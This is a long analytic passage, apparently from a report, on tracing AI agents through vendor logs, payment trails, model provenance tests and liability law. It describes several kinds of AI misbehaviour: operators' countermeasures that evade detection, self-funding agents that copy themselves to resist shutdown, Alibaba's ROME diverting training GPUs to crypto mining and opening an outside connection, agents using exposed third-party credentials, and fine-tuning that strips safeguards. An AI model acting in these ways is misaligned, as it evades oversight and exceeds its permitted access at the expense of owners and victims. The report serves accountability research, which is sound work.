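The results for sets of five properties varied more between settings. The last two columns show how often the search still succeeded when an operator took countermeasures.

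| Setting | Properties that must match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found despite countermeasures | Found if the operator also knew the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Even the low rate of false matches in conversations is a problem for a busy vendor. Suppose one of 10,000 conversations within the time window belongs to the scam agent. The vendor would probably find it, along with about 150 innocent ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list for staff to review. They also tested a stricter rule that requires six of nine properties to match. It would produce about 20 innocent matches, but would find the marked conversation only 79% of the time.

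The authority could also repeat the procedure with a new set of properties. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only two or three of the innocent conversations would match both times, and the chance of finding the scam agent twice would be about 93%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a long, varied conversation that happens to match one set is more likely to match another.

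There are other reasons to expect worse results in practice. The conversations were artificial. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text and may have made the signals look easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

### The cost of searching and the cost of hiding

Searching for an exact code takes little compute. Chocron and colleagues tested searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching tokens, which they assume is how vendors already store the text, was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter. The compute needed depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the whole archive. If traffic were steady, a two-minute window would cover about 1/21,600 of a 30-day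 log.

Searching for properties takes more work because the vendor has to run a classifier on every session in the window. Some vendors already run similar classifiers to catch misuse and could keep the necessary data for a short time in case a request arrives. A victim who reports the harm weeks later would be harder to help because the data may have been deleted by then.

A malicious operator may try to keep the signals from reaching the vendor. Chocron and colleagues therefore chose properties that an agent needs for its work, so that hiding them would also make the agent worse at its task. The hacking agent solved 46% of its challenges without signals, 31% with seven properties added, and 9% when the operator also took countermeasures based on the list of properties. In conversations with nine properties, similar countermeasures reduced detection from 100% to 84.7%, but the agent lost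 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in the messages it received. The most thorough countermeasure in the study would have made the agent lose 84% of its ordinary conversations.

This is good evidence that hiding makes an agent perform worse, but it doesn't establish how much worse. The largest fall in detection, to 19.2%, was in conversations with five properties, while the figures for lost names and numbers come from conversations with nine. The hacking results are also noisy. With five properties, the agent solved 25% of its challenges with countermeasures and 21% without them, in samples of 28 sessions. Some operators may also not mind a worse agent, since a scammer who contacts thousands of people can succeed even if the agent confuses many of them.

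The same search could identify people who have harmed nobody. A government could plant a signal on an opposition party's website and ask vendors whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties, limit how many each party can make, keep records for audit, and withhold unrelated sessions. These safeguards would work better against a prying company than against a government that decides who is authorised.

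### Agents that run on the operator's own machines

The procedure covers only models hosted by a vendor. This includes open models that companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run for their customers, but not a model that an operator runs on machines it controls. The procedure therefore could not trace the intruder who rented eight H100s and attacked a hospital with a downloaded model. The cloud company would have a customer account but normally no access to what the model had read.

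Chocron and colleagues argue that users, even criminals, still usually choose hosted models because these are more capable and easier to use. They mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies. These cases show that some serious attackers use hosted models, but not how many run their own models. Anthropic found the group by monitoring its own service, which would not have revealed an attacker running a downloaded model.

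Downloaded models are a realistic alternative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, say the best of them are less than a year behind the leading closed models and that people can use and modify them without the developer's oversight. Hugging Face ran one, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to investigate the break-in after commercial vendors' safeguards blocked its requests. An attacker with similar hardware could also run such a model, and more attackers would have a reason to if log searches became common.

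### Agents that identify themselves

Agents could also carry identifiers, much as cars carry number plates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information, including whom to contact if something went wrong. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents an identity and a reputation that they can use across services.

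Identifiers are useful when an honest operator's agent malfunctions. If a shop's price-checking agent sends a website millions of requests an hour, the website's owner can look up the shop and call it, without asking a vendor to search its records. This could work even if the shop runs its own model. But the operator has to register the agent, and OpenAI had no reason to register agents that were never meant to reach Hugging Face. A website could refuse unregistered visitors, but OpenAI's agents got in with other people's credentials.

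Identifiers also reveal more about people who have done nothing wrong. Depending on the design, every website might learn who is behind each agent that visits. Chocron and colleagues' procedure requires no registration and reveals an account only after someone makes a request. The two approaches could work together, with identifiers for routine problems and log searches for agents that have no identifier or a false one.

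An identifier is also of little use if the agent's owner can't be found. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an agent on a blockchain whose owner dies or loses the keys that control it. The agent keeps trading under a valid identifier, but no one is left to answer for it. The paper also imagines a 2035 standard that requires every such agent to have a human owner and an heir, and an agent that meets it with a fake human. This is deliberate fiction, but company registers already have a similar problem with nominee shareholders.

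### When the account belongs to another victim

OpenAI and Hugging Face made their match with the help of a storage account belonging to a customer of the storage company who had no part in the attack. The agents had found the customer's credentials exposed on the internet, and they used the account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack files. Tracing those files to the account holder would therefore have led an investigator to another victim.

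OpenAI identified four such accounts, each on a different service, that the agents had entered during the incident. The agents had also found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Any actions the agents took with those credentials would have appeared in Hugging Face's records under the users' names.

Criminals steal access to AI models in the same way. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who had stolen cloud credentials from a poorly secured system and used them to access hosted language models. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day. If one of those attackers had run a scam agent, Chocron and colleagues' procedure could have worked as intended and still identified the account's owner instead of the attacker.

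The payment record would also have led to the wrong person. A cloud company bills the account holder, so when someone steals an account, both the account and payment records name the victim. Investigators normally gain confidence when the two records match, but here the match doesn't show who used the account. Stricter customer checks by compute providers would not help, because the victim is a real customer who would pass them.

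Finding the account is still useful, because the vendor can cancel the stolen credentials and stop the agent. The vendor can also look for signs of theft, such as logins from unfamiliar internet addresses or a sudden increase in spending. Microsoft could see from usage logs that someone was misusing its customers' keys, but it needed a lawsuit and the seizure of a website to identify the people responsible. In a civil case filed in December 2024, it accused a group of using the stolen keys to reach its hosted OpenAI models and selling the access to others. After Microsoft seized a website the group relied on, some members began blaming one another, including in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

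### Agents that earn their own money

So far, every agent has run on an account that some person or company pays for. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss agents that could pay their own running costs. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep running, and can plan and act online, without continuing human involvement. It could also manage its own money, move or copy itself to other machines, and adapt when conditions change.

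They expect such agents to develop in four levels. The last column below applies these levels to tracing.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who pays for its compute | Where a trace might lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with software tools | A human sponsor | The sponsor's accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | The agent, from its own wallet | The company hosting it, and whoever first funded the wallet |
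| 3 | Set up copies of itself on new machines | The agent and its copies | The host of each copy, until it moves |
| 4 | Change its own strategies, tools and code | The agent and its copies | The same hosts and first funder, though perhaps years later |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, covers model use, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and repeated attempts at failed work. At this level, a hosting company can still stop the agent by closing its account, however much money it has. At level 3, closing one account no longer stops the agent, which survives as long as it can start copies faster than others can shut them down.

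Qu and colleagues consider this a near-term possibility, but they offer little evidence for level 2. One person reported that an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. In a 2025 test on freelance projects, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Agents have improved a lot since then, so that result is a poor guide to what they can earn now.

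The price difference between hosted models and rented hardware may help investigators. Qu and colleagues cite a hosted model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent that earned $200 that week would have $32 left for everything else. Renting a single H100 at $2 an hour would cost $336 a week. An agent with little money therefore has a strong reason to buy access to a hosted model, and investigators could then search for it in the vendor's logs. Some of these services accept cryptocurrency, so the search might lead to an account with no verified name, but the vendor could still close the account.

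### Spore.fun and ROME

Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, is an early attempt at agents that fund themselves. Its agents are language models with their own cryptocurrency wallets and social-media accounts. According to Hu and Fangting, the agents raise money by launching tokens, which people can buy and trade, and use it to keep running and create successors. Some lines of agents survived and others died out. The descendants came to behave differently from one another, and some agents exploited the rules of the platforms they used.

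Spore.fun shows that software can hold money and spend it on its own upkeep. It is weaker evidence that agents can support themselves by doing useful work, because their income depended on people speculating in the tokens. A payment trail would lead to the token buyers, who provided the money but may have known nothing about what a particular agent did. It could also lead back to the much smaller number of people who paid to start the first agents.

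Alibaba's ROME, an agent built to write and run code, obtained resources without paying for them. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers on which the team was training ROME. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the traffic kept returning, they compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the alerts coincided with periods when ROME was running code. Without being instructed to, the agent had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mining and had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address.

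This case was much easier to trace than the Hugging Face break-in because one company had both the firewall alerts and the agent's logs. The team in effect searched the logs within a time window, using the suspicious traffic as the signal.

ROME used hardware that Alibaba was already paying for and didn't have to cover its own costs, so it was not a self-sovereign agent. But it shows why the person who pays for compute and the person who profits from it may need to be traced separately. The cloud bill for the mining would lead to Alibaba, but the coins would go to whichever wallet was set in the mining software, and that wallet could belong to anyone.

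### Whom a payment trail reaches

When an AI agent holds a cryptocurrency wallet, its payments may be easier to follow than a company's. Most blockchains publish every transaction, so an investigator can see what an address received and spent without asking a bank. But the address alone doesn't show whose it is. Investigators usually have the best chance of finding a name at the point where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, since many exchanges have to check their customers' identities.

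The result also depends on how the agent's creator arranges the money. Qu and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- The agent and its copies share a wallet that the creator set up, so the creator can take money out or cut off their funds.
- Each copy has its own wallet but sends part of its surplus to one it shares with the creator, as a kind of tax.
- Each copy keeps everything it earns, and the creator receives nothing.

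They expect the first two to appear earlier, because creators will want to profit. In both, money flows back to the creator, who may be identified when they convert it into dollars. In the third, the trail may lead only to the first deposit, which somebody had to make before the agent could earn anything. If that person used an exchange that checks identities, its records may contain their name, if the exchange still has those records years later.

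Hu and Fangting are more pessimistic. They consider agents that run on decentralised networks of computers, inside sealed areas of a processor where not even the person who deployed an agent can read its keys. Responsibility is then spread among model providers, hardware makers, compute networks and token holders, and according to Hu and Fangting, none of them can see what the agent is doing or stop it.

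Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, doubt that a wallet gives an agent this kind of independence. They distinguish an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to resist being shut down, and a wallet provides neither. It lets the agent make payments without a person approving each one, but ordinary payment systems can do that too. Whoever runs the agent's model or servers may still be able to switch them off.

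Allen and colleagues are right about the wallet, but Hu and Fangting's argument also depends on the sealed hardware and the decentralised network. The survey itself lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and asks for research on which of these dangers are realistic. Even on a decentralised network, the owner of a computer can unplug it without seeing what it is running. The agent would then survive only if other owners kept accepting its money. Hu and Fangting's claim that nobody can stop it is therefore too strong for any single machine, but more plausible for a network whose members don't coordinate.

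Dispersal also matters less while the creator is still involved. A hardware maker may know nothing about a particular agent, but someone wrote its instructions, started it and funded its wallet. If investigators can find that person, the agent's independence may be a weak defence. California law generally prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding civil liability solely because it acted autonomously, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026).

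## Systems built with several parties' compute

Tracing an agent to the person who started it can still leave out most of the computing behind the agent. Its model may be a modified version of another company's model, or may have learned from the answers of a rival's chatbot. It may also have been trained across hundreds of volunteers' computers. Each contributor has records of its own part, but often no record connects the parts.

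### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", roughly the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models alike.

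Suppose a legal-software company takes a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and trains it further on court documents, using $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{24}}{3 \times 10^{25}} = \frac{1}{6}$$

That is less than a third, so the company doesn't take on a provider's duties. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%, and errors of that size wouldn't change the result. If the company had used 30% more compute than estimated and the original developer 30% less, the share would still be only 31%.

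The result does depend on whether the company can find out how much compute the original model used. If a modifier can't be expected to know this figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The company's $5 \times 10^{24}$ exceeds that, so the same work would make it a provider under this limit. The original developer's documentation file contains the original model's total, but the Code of Practice doesn't require the developer to share it with companies that build on the model.

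A modifier that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the related safety duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the European Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ten million tokens would take only about $2.9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or about 0.00003% of its pre-training compute.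 The one-third limit is an indicator for a broader test of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore argue that a small but dangerous change meets the test, but a modifier who relied on the one-third limit would have kept no records of it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It may be unclear who counts as the modifier of a model. For example, OpenAI's customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's machines and never receive the parameters, and the guidelines suggest that control of the parameters may be an important factor.

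Suppose someone merges two models, each trained with $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, by averaging their parameters. The guidelines add the two totals, so the merged model's training compute counts as $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The Act therefore presumes that the merged model poses systemic risk, although it did not presume this of either original. Averaging takes almost no compute, so the one-third test gives little help in deciding whether whoever merged the models is the provider.

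In both cases, investigators may lack a record connecting the new model to the models it was made from and to whoever changed them. A fine-tuning run may cost only a few dollars, so investigators are unlikely to find it in a bill.

### Recognising a model by its answers

A modified model usually keeps some of its parent's behavior, including its mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses those mistakes to test whether two models are related. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the parent gets wrong. The parent must strongly favor the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The suspect model then answers the 40 questions, with the options in several orders, and the test counts how often it makes the parent's mistakes.

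In one example, the parent was the base version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. The chat version matched the base version on 39 of the 40 questions, while a newer Qwen model with a separate origin matched it on 10.

The table compares Stemma with an older test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, which measures how often two models choose the same next token.

| Test | Tested by | Pairs of models | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
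|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | Zhang and colleagues | 770 | 87.8% | 1% |
| Stemma, with varied prompts and settings | Zhang and colleagues | 1,260 | 93.5% | 1% |
| Nikolic's test | Zhang and colleagues | 770 | 19.4% | 1% |
| Nikolic's test | *Witness Overlap* (2026) | 2,560 | 91.3% | 0.04% |

The two results for Nikolic's test probably differ so much because of how the researchers put the questions. Zhang and colleagues questioned many of the parents in plain text but many of the suspects through chat formatting, which surrounds the user's words with extra text. When they used plain text throughout, Nikolic's test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking pairs overall, though Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% error rate. A chatbot on a stranger's website normally adds formatting, so the poor result is probably the better guide to how Nikolic's test would do there.

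A 1% error rate is acceptable for checking one suspicion, but less so for a search. Investigators who compared a model against 1,000 possible parents could expect about ten false matches and would still have a 12% chance of missing the true parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that produces a shortlist and limits how often unrelated models get onto it. With a 5% error limit and two true relatives among 50 candidates, the shortlist averaged 2.1 models and had a coverage rate of 96%. Such a shortlist would be useful for merged models, which have more than one parent.

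These tests can therefore often identify the legal-software company's starting model. They can't identify the company or show that it used a sixth of the original compute. A resemblance between two models also doesn't show which came first, though release dates may. Zhang and colleagues didn't test models whose developers were trying to avoid detection. Such a developer could retrain a model on the public question set that includes the 40 used in the tests, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions as well. They advise against attributing a model on their scores alone.

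### Distillation through other people's accounts

A fine-tuned model contains its parent's parameters, but a distilled "student" model learns only from a "teacher" model's answers, so the teacher's developer may have no evidence except its own customer records. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies took billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but accuse the companies of evading regional restrictions and breaking the vendors' terms of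 use.

According to the agencies, the companies used "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass requests to American models. They also used resellers whose systems automatically obscure customer data, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a vendor blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). DeepSeek had given a more specific answer a year earlier, during *Nature*'s peer review of its R1 paper. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which may have contained text written by such models.

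Release dates cast doubt on one part of the accusation. The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and all three of the listed models came out in the second half of 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

The American companies had already traced some of the accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the law and national security site Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so many of the accounts may not have looked suspicious on their own. Anthropic said it had connected them through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure.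 The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Data attached to the requests it attributed to Moonshot matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff.

The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. According to Just Security, another legal site, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

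Each vendor sees only its own part of a campaign spread over several services, so the agencies recommend that model vendors, cloud companies and resellers compare their records. Even a complete set of account records would show only who collected the answers, not whether they were used for training. A laboratory might have used them to compare Claude with its own model. The student model's developer has the list of training data that would settle the question. The European Commission's template for public summaries of training data asks developers to name the models they used to generate synthetic data, but a company that broke another's terms has a reason to leave that out.

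### Whose compute is behind a distilled model

Suppose a developer collects ten billion tokens of a teacher's answers and uses them to train a student the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The compute comes from three places:

- The student's developer trains on the answers, which takes $6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.
- The teacher's vendor generates the answers. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters on each token (an assumed figure), at two operations per parameter, this takes about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.
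- The teacher's developer had already trained the teacher, perhaps with $10^{26}$ FLOP.

The answers are valuable mainly because of the teacher's training, which in this example took 50,000 times as much compute as generating them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the student's total must include the compute used to generate non-public answers, even those the developer later discarded. But it doesn't include the compute that trained the teacher. If the student had already used $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the distillation would raise its total by about 0.05% and leave it below the systemic-risk threshold, however much the distillation improved the student.

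Excluding the teacher's training compute makes practical sense, because the student's developer usually can't know how much was used. Counting it in full for every student would also attribute the same $10^{26}$ FLOP to hundreds of models. But the exclusion means that similar kinds of borrowing lead to very different compute totals, since merging two models adds their totals together while distilling one into the other adds almost nothing.

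The same question arises about money. The agencies call DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At Anthropic's list price of $15 per million tokens for answers from Claude Sonnet 4, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of the published figure. The omitted cost is large only if it includes the cost of developing the teacher model, which DeepSeek didn't pay.

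### Identifying the teacher

A vendor can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's answers. The watermark is a slight preference for certain words, set by a secret key. Readers don't notice it, but a student model trained on the answers may pick it up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) distilled 1,200 students for each of several watermark settings and tested them for traces of the mark. Across experiments with different teachers, the test flagged 96 to 100% of each teacher's students. It was designed to flag no more than 5% of models that weren't trained on watermarked answers.

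The students had between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in the agencies' accusation. Detection also fell at a stricter 1% error limit. When the teacher's answers varied less and the watermark depended on sequences of three tokens, the test caught only about half of the students. More importantly for this dispute, a vendor has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers.

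Other tests don't need a watermark. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the student's original base model as a reference and tries to identify the teacher from four candidates. Outsiders rarely have a closed developer's base model. The paper also warns that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. A student that resembles Claude might have learned directly from Claude, from another model that had learned from Claude, or from Claude's answers on public web pages.

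DeepSeek's explanation about web pages is therefore hard to rule out from resemblance alone. The case would be much stronger if, in addition to a match, account records showed that the company's staff collected large numbers of answers shortly before training. The test would then provide some of the missing evidence of what the staff did with those answers.

### Training on many owners' computers

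One company can spread a training run over several data centres and still hold all the records. Google did this with Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023, on its own chips, using an estimated $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Runs that connect different owners' computers over the internet are much smaller. The compute figures below come from the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Who could contribute |
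|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | Anyone |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6.0 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Anyone |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Still in training in March 2026 | Not final | Approved participants |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest documented run of this kind. Its compute was about a hundredth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's and a twentieth of the European systemic-risk threshold. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results on standard tests that are competitive with those of models trained in ordinary data centres, although the training data and methods differed. Open participation therefore seems able to produce a useful model.

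The organisers' records depend on who may join. If organisers approve participants, they have a list of them, though the names may be of limited use. INTELLECT-1's public description credits companies such as Hugging Face alongside people who appear only under pseudonyms. Covenant-72B used a blockchain to coordinate and reward its contributors. This leaves a lasting public record of the wallets that took part, but an investigator would still have to find out who owned them.

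Pluralis-8B shows how small each contribution can be. According to *Agora* (2026), its training took 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics cards, plus a few run by the operators. If the contributors had done all the work in equal shares, each machine would have performed about $7.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do in seven hours. Compute thresholds would not apply to such a contributor, and satellites could not find one.

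European law assigns responsibility to whoever organised the training run, which avoids having to trace every contributor. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model developed for a consortium is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. This works well when a company wrote the software and chose the data, but it would work less well if the participants knew one another only by their cryptocurrency wallet addresses and made decisions by vote.

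Investigators may still need to identify a particular contributor, for example one who deliberately corrupted the training. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier volunteer run whose organisers checked participants against an approved list but assumed that all their calculations were correct. Such a run lacks a record of what each approved participant contributed. Behavioural tests can't supply that record, because everyone's work ends up in the same parameters. The tests might show that a chatbot descends from Covenant-72B, but not whose computers trained Covenant-72B.

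Some of these systems also divide the model itself. In Pluralis-8B's run, no party ever held all the parameters, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes a way to prevent anyone from assembling them. Investigators who seized one computer would find a fragment that they couldn't run or match to the finished model's hash. But if nobody can download the whole model, people can use it only through the network, whose organisers could keep records of users' requests.

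### Open models in strangers' hands

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, the site that hosts the file may record an account or internet address for each download, but those records don't cover copies that people pass on. Even perfect records of the training run would not identify an intruder who used the model to attack a hospital.

The European rules also require fewer records from developers of open models. A developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there. The European Commission exempts a developer from this duty if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and doesn't make money from the model, provided the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data, but a European investigator with further questions about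 the training may have nobody in the EU to ask.

Provider status can also move from one company to another without any new training. If a developer clearly prohibits distribution and use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. That company might then need to document a training run whose records it has never seen.

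In the hospital attack, investigators lack records of the machine that ran the model and the person who controlled it. A behavioural test could help them decide where to look for such records, though it can't supply them. If a scammer's chatbot matches a model that only its developer hosts, investigators can ask the developer to search its logs for the account. If the chatbot matches an open model, the account is more likely to be with a cloud company or a hosting service, or there may be no account.

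Stemma's 93.5% detection rate comes from tests in which Zhang and colleagues gave the same models different instructions, roles and settings, as chatbot operators do. The questioning took only 38 seconds, but the suspect model had to answer several versions of each of 40 exam questions, which a scammer's chatbot might refuse to do. Investigators also need the parent model's internal probabilities to choose the questions, and if that model is closed, they would probably have to get the probabilities from its developer. They can't question an agent that has already left the hospital's network unless they find a running copy. Even if they matched that copy to an open model, thousands of other people's copies could match just as well.

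## When being traced makes a party answerable

Even if investigators found the right copy of a model, the machines it ran on and everyone who paid for them, they would still have to decide who should answer for the harm. The usual argument for holding a supplier answerable has four premises:

1. Supply: a record shows that the party supplied compute or money to an AI system.
2. Knowledge: the party knew, or should have known, how others would use the system.
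3. Control: it could have refused or stopped.
4. Contribution: what it supplied contributed to the harm.

If all four hold, the party is supposed to be answerable for the harm.

The conditions about knowledge, control and contribution are older than AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible. He argued that officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming only the official at the top and blaming the whole group equally. Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, in the paper that *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* revisits. She also described "ownership without liability", in which companies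 claim the rights to software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

### Four suppliers to one fraud

Consider a start-up that trains a model to imitate people's voices and then uses it to trick pensioners into sending money. Four parties helped it:

- A cloud company rented it the machines that made the first calls. The company keeps usage logs, but nobody reads them.
- A public computing centre gave it 50,000 free chip-hours to train the model. The start-up had applied for them to restore the voices of people with throat cancer.
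- An investor owns 15% of the start-up and appoints one of its five directors.
- A lender financed 200 chips, which the start-up used for later calls. The lender can seize the chips if the start-up defaults.

All four meet the supply condition, though their records differ. The cloud company has bills and logs for the dates of the calls. The computing centre has no payment to trace, but its application form includes the researchers' names and a stated purpose, which a cloud bill doesn't. The investor's records show a payment to the start-up but don't link it to particular machines. The lender's file probably lists the chips by serial number.

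The company that sold the start-up its electricity also meets the condition, but few people would blame it for the fraud. Showing that someone supplied the start-up therefore gives investigators little more than a list of parties to question. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* reports that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations supply which in AI, so investigators may not find all four suppliers.

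### Unread logs and the meaning of knowledge

Whether a supplier "knew" depends on which rule applies.

| Standard | Where it applies | Do unread logs protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Contributory copyright infringement in the United States | Generally yes |
| Actual knowledge | Aiding and abetting, as a federal court in Florida applied it in 2025 | Usually |
| Awareness of a high probability | American export controls | Not if it avoided learning the obvious |
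| What a reasonable company would have foreseen | Negligence, and some academic proposals | Not if reading them would have revealed the harm |

The stricter standards for proving knowledge give a cloud company a reason not to read its logs. A victim's lawyer can use what staff wrote about anything suspicious they noticed there, but may have no such evidence if nobody read the logs.

Reading the logs might not have helped in this case, though. They record chips, hours and network traffic, and a service making 5,000 fraudulent calls a day could look much like one reminding patients about appointments. It is hard to argue that the company should have known something it could not have learned from its logs. The argument would be stronger if a bank had written to the company three times to complain about the account.

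The computing centre knew the stated purpose, which was false. The centre's usage records wouldn't have exposed the lie, because training a voice model was what it had approved. But it could have checked whether the hospital named in the application was really a partner.

The director the investor appointed may have noticed that the start-up had plenty of revenue but no identifiable customers. Courts don't automatically attribute a director's knowledge to the shareholder who appointed them, partly because directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality. The lender also sees the accounts, but will probably read them only for signs that the start-up might struggle to repay.

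### Twitter v. Taamneh

The leading American case on general services is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub for the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that holds liable anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money.

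The court used a test from an earlier case, with three parts:

- someone committed a wrongful act that caused an injury;
- the defendant was generally aware of its role in an illegal activity;
- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

The family met the first two parts but failed the third. To judge whether help is substantial, courts consider the nature of the act, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, its relationship with the wrongdoer and its state of mind. Weaker evidence of knowledge requires stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa.

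All nine justices ruled for the companies. The companies had dealt with ISIS at arm's length, through services open to everyone, and the complaint was mainly that they had failed to remove it. To be liable, they also had to have assisted the nightclub attack itself, not just ISIS in general. The court observed, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that people would not normally accuse a phone company of aiding drug deals, even if its conference calls made the deals easier.

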